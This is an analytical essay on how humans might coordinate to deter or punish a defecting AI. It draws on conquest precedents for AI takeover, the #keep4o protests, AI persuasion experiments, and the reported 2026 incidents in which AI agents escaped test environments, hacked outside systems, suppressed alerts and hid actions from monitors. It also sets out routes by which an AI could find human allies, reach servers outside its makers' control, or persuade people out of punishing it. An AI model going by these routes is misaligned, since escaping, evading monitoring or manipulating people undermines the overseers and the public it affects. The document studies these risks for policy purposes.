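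Cortés began the siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 900 Spaniards. He put the number of Tlaxcalans at more than 50,000, and estimates of the whole native force go as high as 200,000. If he was right about the Tlaxcalans, Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. The figures are rough, and the Spaniards who recorded them wanted to justify the conquest. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented it as a just war.

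The Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them spoils, land and freedom from tribute. Under Spanish rule they kept their own government and some privileges, but they did pay tribute, and epidemics killed most of the population over the following century. The city of Huejotzingo, which had also fought for Cortés, complained to the Spanish king in 1560 that its tribute had become ruinous. Both peoples could bargain while the Spaniards needed their soldiers, but more Spaniards kept arriving after the victory, and the allies mattered less. A state that sheltered an AI defector would also risk losing its bargaining power, since the AI could copy itself much faster than Spain could send ships.

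### Conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque are precedents for an AI takeover. He was answering the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. Cortés arrived with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire with a similarly small force. Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had local forces fighting on their side.

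Kokotajlo accepts that better weapons helped, but he doesn't think they were enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, taught them to use it and left. He attributes the rest of the conquerors' success to strategy and diplomacy, in which they had practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The conquerors knew which promises they could safely break and how to win allies, while local rulers often misjudged the Spanish.

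An AI with a modest advantage might get humans to do most of its fighting. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end the advisers rule in practice and have obedient humans to put down any rebellion.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, was among those who objected that Kokotajlo had underrated smallpox and the other European diseases that devastated the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He also argued that an epidemic could hardly have cut an empire's strength by more than 90%, and that even then the empire would have been far stronger than the invaders. The main disagreement is over whether a society that loses most of its people loses power only in proportion. Barnett thought it would lose far more, because its government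 and chain of command would collapse. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but he dropped that qualification after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that his overall opinion has not changed.

The order of events favors Kokotajlo's explanation of why people joined the invader. Tlaxcala allied itself with Cortés in September 1519, and smallpox did not reach central Mexico until 1520, so the epidemic can't explain the alliance. Smallpox probably did help Cortés win, because it killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the city's defenders in the months before the siege, although it also killed one of Tlaxcala's rulers.

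Kokotajlo may give the conquerors too much credit for decisions their allies made for their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Mexica long before the Spanish arrived, and they could reasonably have believed they were using Cortés. An AI could not count on finding such allies wherever it needed them, and any allies it found would have their own plans for it after the war. But this objection also makes coalition defection easier to imagine, because if the alliance depended more on old grievances than on Spanish cunning, an AI with no special talent for diplomacy could find partners wherever a state feels threatened by its neighbors.

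Another objection is that humans design and test AI systems and can keep a way to switch them off, whereas Cortés was an invader over whom nobody in Mexico had such control. An AI starts out dependent on hardware and electricity that people provide, so its makers can restrict it long before it looks for allies. However, Cortés spoke none of the local languages and relied on two interpreters, one of them an enslaved woman named Malintzin. An AI would not have this handicap, and one that already drafts a government's letters and keeps its accounts would know whom to approach and what to offer. Its makers would also lose their advantage if it reached servers they did not control, which a friendly government could provide.

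### Wars with humans and AIs on both sides

Barnett doubts that future wars would set humans against AIs. He expects AIs to have conflicts with one another, with humans on both sides. Another writer raised the case of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies itself with North Korea. Writers on AI safety would usually call such an AI misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. Barnett answered that it would be misaligned with the United States but not with North Korea, and that an AI loyal to the United States would pose much the same problem for North Korea. He thinks wars result mostly from the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace, since agents with different values can live together under law.

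The other writer agreed that an escaped AI would probably look for human allies and that existing conflicts make it much less likely that all humans would act together. But he thought the example involved a technical failure as well as a political one. OpenAI presumably did not want its AI to escape, so better control of the AI would have prevented the problem even if the dispute with North Korea had remained unresolved.

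If Barnett is right, whether an AI counts as a defector depends on whose agreement it broke. An AI that steals from American companies while faithfully serving North Korea has defected only from its relationship with the companies. North Korea would want the punishment to fail, like the states that break sanctions for political reasons. It would therefore not be a free rider, and an offer to share the costs would not win it over.

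Enemies can agree on a narrow rule that benefits both. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the eradication of smallpox during the Cold War. Two hostile governments might agree to return or delete any AI that escapes from the other, because each would fear losing its own. A government thinking of sheltering such an AI would also have to consider that, having deserted one owner, it might desert the next.

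### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People may also protect an AI because they are attached to it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The protests after OpenAI withdrew it show that people will resist switching off an AI they value. But GPT-4o had broken no agreement, so the protests don't show that people would support a defector.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and protests within hours. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters. This time OpenAI kept to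 its date, although outside developers could still use versions of the model in their own software.

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it was now retiring the model because it had improved the personality of newer ones and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not say how many people that was. The protesters objected that the percentage was based on about 800 million users, most of whom could not use GPT-4o because they did not pay. 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, but the number would be lower if OpenAI counted only those who open ChatGPT on a given day.

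Far fewer people campaigned. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each on average. Even if every account belonged to a different GPT-4o user, that would be less than 1% of the 800,000. Many others may have cared without posting, but a small, persistent group produced most of the visible resistance.

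Of the posts that made a demand, 42% called for OpenAI to restore or keep access to the model, 46% called for it to explain and answer for its decisions, and about 20% called for users to have more control over which model they used. These percentages are approximate because a smaller AI model sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has so far checked only its sorting of users' reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

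The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) went further. It called for continued access, a signed apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run it. If OpenAI refused, members would cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February. This threatened boycott to protect an AI faced the same free-rider problem as efforts to punish one.

Releasing the weights would matter most for any later punishment, because OpenAI alone could then no longer switch the model off. Only 3.5% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection asked for open weights or other ways to preserve the model independently. Some users tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). If the same people tried to rebuild an AI that others were punishing, they would be helping it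 rather than only protesting.

Attachment was a common motive but not the only one. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025 and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and dependence on the model for work in about 13%. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A better model may satisfy someone who needs help with work, but it would not replace a companion like Rui. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. People who want to shut down a popular AI might therefore meet less resistance if they gave notice and explained their reasons, but notice would also give a dangerous AI time to prepare.

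The protests probably delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI faced annoyed customers, could harmlessly leave the old model available, and had no urgent reason to refuse. After a serious defection, by contrast, the public would want the AI stopped, and some of its admirers would feel betrayed. But GPT-4o did not organize its own defense. According to the protesters, OpenAI even instructed it to describe the move to a newer model as positive. An AI that controlled its own messages could ask millions of users attached to it for help. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

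### How many people might side with an AI

Surveys suggest that many people care about how humans treat AI but also want to be able to control it. In a 2023 survey of Americans by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, 71% said sentient AI should be treated with respect and 38% supported legal rights for it. Yet 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, so at least about a third of respondents favored both respect and the ban. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, notes that the institute repeated the survey in 2025, after emotional relationships with chatbots had become more common, so the 2023 figures may be out of date.

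A newer poll, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 about the most advanced AI systems. Across parties and age groups, more voters than not wanted companies to build the most powerful AI only if people could shut it down. When asked to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation.

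Neither survey asked people whether they would switch off a particular AI they used every day. A person can insist on an off switch for AI in general and still object to having their own assistant switched off. Support for AI rights is also a poor measure of support for a defector, since Salib and Goldstein want such rights partly to deter AIs from defecting.

In the 1,000-human example, if the 38% who support legal rights for AI only refused to punish the AI, 620 people would remain, well above the threshold of 334. But if all 380 gave the AI as much as a punisher takes away, the other 620 could not deter it. Most supporters of AI rights would presumably do neither for an AI that had robbed people, but the AI might try to change their minds.

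### Talking people out of a punishment

AI systems are already better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

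The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers, and the best performers could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
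| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

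The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also almost as likely to suspect a truthful partner of lying as an untruthful one, so an AI that wanted to deceive people about its own conduct might not need to be careful with the facts.

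When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But an AI defector would only need to change people's minds until the boycott failed, and it could talk to them again. Among the 1,000 humans, deterrence almost disappears when each person's chance of preparing falls from 40% to 30%.

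A ten-point drop on an opinion scale is not the same as a ten-percentage-point drop in the chance that someone acts, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving up a supplier. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, and the AI was not defending itself. People who knew that an AI had cheated others might refuse to talk to it or discount what it told them.

Punishers could give the AI fewer opportunities to persuade people by agreeing beforehand on sanctions that start automatically once an independent body confirms a breach. Thousands of customers would then have no new decision for the AI to influence, although it could still try to persuade the few people who decide whether a breach occurred.

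## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and who responded

No such automatic sanctions existed in 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, and that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside organizations during security tests.

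The agents at Hugging Face were AI defectors only in a loose sense. They had no agreement with the company to break, and nothing suggests they wanted money or feared shutdown. They were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents still show who could stop an AI system and what they chose to do.

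### The responses

Without knowing whose system was responsible, Hugging Face contained the intrusion, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

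OpenAI restricted its own models several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model at the end of September.

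Other developers took similar steps. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC planned to demand information from the companies and compel their executives to testify.

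The White House preferred cooperation to new rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The week before the accord, Trump had written that he would "only encourage AI" and leave any restraint to the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

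On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

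Two lawsuits over the breach followed. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

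California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls dangerous, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law when he filed the case, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

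### Customers who stayed

Some of OpenAI's largest potential punishers became bigger customers. In early August, weeks after the attack, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for US government work, though one of them had taken part in the attack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). On 10 September, OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency that waives a license fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments.

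Around the time of Bonta's lawsuit, in which California was a plaintiff, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the state's agencies and local governments, again with no monthly fee and half-price usage. In *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, OpenAI invited them to a webinar on 10 December.

The discounts are weak evidence that OpenAI was buying off opposition, though they resemble the ones that could keep customers out of a boycott. The federal agreement built on an offer made the previous year, before any of the breaches. Customers also had a reason to think the breach didn't concern them, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model with reduced safeguards, not the one an agency would be buying for help with translations.

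California's position also shows that a state isn't a single player. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so one official can sue a company while others buy from it. Bonta sued despite the state's large financial interest in AI. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This financial interest may matter more when a court order would seriously reduce the state's income.

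### The owner could act alone

OpenAI's agents reached other organizations' computers, but OpenAI was running the models behind them and could end the tests itself, so nobody had to organize a boycott to stop them. Under the best-shot rule, one actor's sanction is enough, and here that actor was the agents' owner. OpenAI could also pause training across the company without help from customers, rival developers or foreign governments.

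However, OpenAI did not use this power early enough to protect Hugging Face. According to its own technical report, summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A single owner doesn't need a coalition, but still has to notice the problem and decide that stopping is worth the loss.

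The September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the model's behavior within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). If this is true, a single company with full control of the system took two hours to stop the run after detecting the problem, and an alliance of thirty governments would probably have taken much longer.

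An owner also controls much of what outsiders know. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents. Still, a customer or government that hears about only a third of the cases can't judge whether the owner is using its power well.

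The owner may not see everything either. In the lawsuit, Bonta says OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

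OpenAI's own account is more reassuring. It had teams of agents try to escape during the September pause, and they found ways to reach the internet. But OpenAI said that agents couldn't "trivially exploit" any of these while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That leaves open whether a more capable model could do it with some effort. If an AI can hide from its owner, the threat of being switched off deters it much less, because the owner won't know when to act.

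Two proposals for making owners act came up in California in the autumn. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 20 October, OpenAI supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. Two weeks later, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a paper. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions both. According to the complaint, OpenAI was able to stop the run in September but was slow to do so. If that is right, an automatic trigger would have helped more than another switch.

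Outsiders can pressure one identifiable company much more easily than they can punish an AI directly. OpenAI is headquartered in California, and the state's courts can issue orders to it. In this case people coordinate through the law, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

### What a pause costs the firm that makes it

A developer that pauses gives up progress while its rivals continue, but much of the safety benefit goes to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five developers. Each one that pauses loses 10, but its pause benefits all five by 3 each, because a disaster at one company would damage them all. A developer that pauses alone ends up 7 worse off. If all five pause, each gains 15 and loses 10, so each ends up 5 better off. But if the other four pause, the fifth gains 12 by carrying on, instead of 5 by joining them. Each developer therefore prefers a joint pause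 to no pause, but would rather let the others pause while it continues. No developer's calculation includes the benefit to the public, which could be far larger.

Anthropic's behavior in 2026 fits this example. Until February, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, included a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, which Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

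The exception for a company with a large lead makes sense in these terms. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead, so it loses less by pausing than a developer with rivals close behind. But outsiders can't easily check how large a lead is, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to underestimate its own.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It did not commit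 to slowing down alone, although Amodei thought the danger was severe and close.

Anthropic would take some steps alone and others only if other companies joined, which is what we would expect from the five-developer example. A company that uses outside evaluators gives up some privacy and staff time, but good evaluators protect it from its own mistakes. Slowing down means giving up much more, and it helps competitors. The free-rider problem may not have been the only obstacle, though, because a leading company could also benefit from an agreement that keeps rivals from catching up.

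OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay's call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. Altman's promise shows that one company's commitment can prompt another to match it when doing so requires little sacrifice. Companies did not exchange similar commitments on the pace of development, and the president did not intend to impose a slowdown.

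OpenAI's pauses are the main evidence on the other side, since it stopped some of its most valuable work without a guarantee that its rivals would do the same. But it had unusually strong private reasons to pause. Its agents had attacked another company, lawsuits were likely, and, according to California's complaint, agents had obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In the example, these reasons would raise the developer's own benefit of pausing from 3 to more than 10. The pauses were also short. The September one lasted 11 days, and OpenAI ended it once it was satisfied with its own repairs.

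Some of the burdens last longer than a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the models use, Профиль reports. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for training. Punishing only the company with the most visible incident also gives rivals an advantage. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major AI lab. His objection is a poor defence against the claim that OpenAI was careless, but it is a fair point about deterrence. If a court makes one developer slow down, some of its business may go to others with the same weaknesses.

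The FTC's investigation and the White House accord avoid part of this problem because they cover several companies at once. The accord is voluntary and sets no fixed penalty for missing a deadline, though its dates make it easier to see who has fallen behind. Its six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, are all American, so a company that slowed down to comply would still have to worry about Chinese developers. After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia also started an alliance that plans joint safety standards for agents. More than 100 organizations have joined, but joining requires little of them, so a membership that large is easy to get.

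### Punishing a developer and punishing an AI

Almost every sanction in 2026 targeted a developer. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and dismissed stories of rogue AI as science fiction, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when a tool does what a person tells it to, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His comparison doesn't quite fit, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a company can be responsible for failing to contain something dangerous even if it never ordered the damage, as California argues.

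A penalty on the developer deters the AI itself only if the AI cares about it. Let g be what the AI gains by a breach, F the fine on its developer, and w the weight that the AI gives to the developer's losses. If the fine is certain, it deters the AI when

wF > g.

If w is 0, no fine is large enough to deter the AI. w might be positive for an AI that wants its developer to prosper, or for one that merely depends on the developer for computing power. The July agents appeared to care about solving a test. Nobody has shown that the threat of a billion-dollar fine on OpenAI would have changed their behavior.

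Stopping the agents afterwards may not have punished them either. An agent that exists only for one test has no later rounds to lose, so its discount factor is effectively zero. The threat of shutdown could deter a system with long-term plans, like the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model, and a fine could deter one that owned money and wanted to keep it, but it is not clear that the agents in July met either condition.

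The penalty can still prevent breaches if it makes the developer change the AI or its surroundings. OpenAI restricted internet access, separated its test environments more strictly and increased monitoring. These measures can work even on an AI that cares only about its test score. Retraining can also work, because it changes what the AI tries to do. Neither approach requires the AI to understand or fear the penalty.

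How much the developer changes depends on the size of the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two OpenAI entities so far. If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, or $5,000 per incident. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing power for its most capable models, and monitoring them adds $20 million. If the monitoring prevented 20 incidents a year, it would pay for itself only if each incident cost the developer at least $1 million, which is 200 times the $5,000 penalty.

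A court could instead count each misled user as a separate violation. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction would directly require monitoring systems and secure test environments, whatever the size of the fine, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains.

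Fines could also discourage developers from looking for breaches. The figure of 80 comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general, and Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and discovered that its models had hacked three organizations. A company fined for each incident it reports might review fewer runs. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the penalty for hiding an incident much larger than the penalty for having one. Part of California's case already concerns allegedly misleading statements about safety.

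A developer under pressure might also train a model to avoid the breaches that monitors catch. The model could then learn either to avoid breaches or to avoid getting caught. The authorities would not be able to tell which for a while, since reported incidents would fall in both cases.

### An AI outside its owner's control

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled the computers running the models. Its repairs after July included tighter protection for the models' weights, to make them harder to copy and run elsewhere. If a copy did get out and spread across several countries, stopping it would change from a best-shot problem, where one capable actor is enough, to a weakest-link problem, where the result depends on the country that does the least.

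Researchers have written much less about incidents in which an AI already operates outside anyone's control than about how to prevent them. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for such incidents. Its two parts are containing and neutralizing the AI, and preparing infrastructure and institutions so that society can withstand the damage. Both require people to work in advance on an incident they may never face.

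The research organization RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants acted as senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the exercise, emphasizes that states need to identify the attacker before they can respond together. After Hugging Face publicly disclosed its breach, five days passed before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. If an AI had no owner, nobody would come forward to identify it, and each government might suspect a rival state.

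Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do in the worst case. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He looks for measures that have global reach and that the United States might conceivably take alone and quickly. On examination, most of them depend on other people after all:

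| Measure | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing the main internet routes | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States |
| Shutting down the internet's central address directory | All 12 organizations that run it: nine American, one Swedish, one Dutch and one Japanese |
| Disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with nearly unanimous international agreement |
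| Nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics | No one for the launch, but other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating |

The directory is the easiest case on the list. If each of the 12 operators had a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would comply would be only about 54%. If the American government could compel the nine American operators, that chance would rise to about 86%, because only three decisions would remain uncertain. Allied governments would consult one another, so the real decisions wouldn't be independent. Vermeer doubts that losing the directory would stop a capable AI, even if every operator complied.

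Disconnecting the internet would also remove the means people use to organize. All three ways of disconnecting it would at best contain the AI. People would then have to eliminate the remaining copies and, as Vermeer points out, coordinate this without the internet. Each country would have to clear the machines on its own territory, and any country that did this badly could leave a copy that the others would have to deal with when the connections came back.

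Using nuclear weapons would be the most dangerous option. Without communication and credible signals beforehand, it would look exactly like a nuclear first strike to other governments. The explosions could also disable power and computers that people needed to fight the AI. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to be met.

He also considers specialized AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or remove it from infected machines. A single government might be able to release them, so they would need the least agreement in advance. But they are speculative and could get out of control themselves. Other countries would also have to tolerate a foreign program acting on their computers, and some might try to remove it.

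Vermeer's measures are meant to defeat an AI that has already become a catastrophic threat. He leaves deterrence and persuasion aside, though he thinks they are probably important to a complete strategy. As threats, his measures have the weakness Barrett describes in harsh punishments, because they would also hurt the punishers enormously. An AI that took something valuable but left society working could reasonably expect that nobody would shut down the world's internet in response.

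Threats of smaller measures would be easier to believe. If governments knew where an AI was running, they could cut power to that data centre or region, which Vermeer considers better than nuclear explosions. Cutting power to each location would require the agreement of only one operator or government, but every location would have to lose power before the AI could copy itself elsewhere.

Vermeer concludes that acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. The US–China channel could help by letting each government warn the other that an AI had escaped or that an unusual military action was not an attack. Both sides would have to reveal something about their own systems. At a conference on 2 November, Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy projects at OpenAI, urged American negotiators to consider what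 information they could expect in return for what they shared. That is sensible advice for a negotiation between rivals, but a warning about an escaped AI is most useful in the first hours, before either side has had time to bargain.
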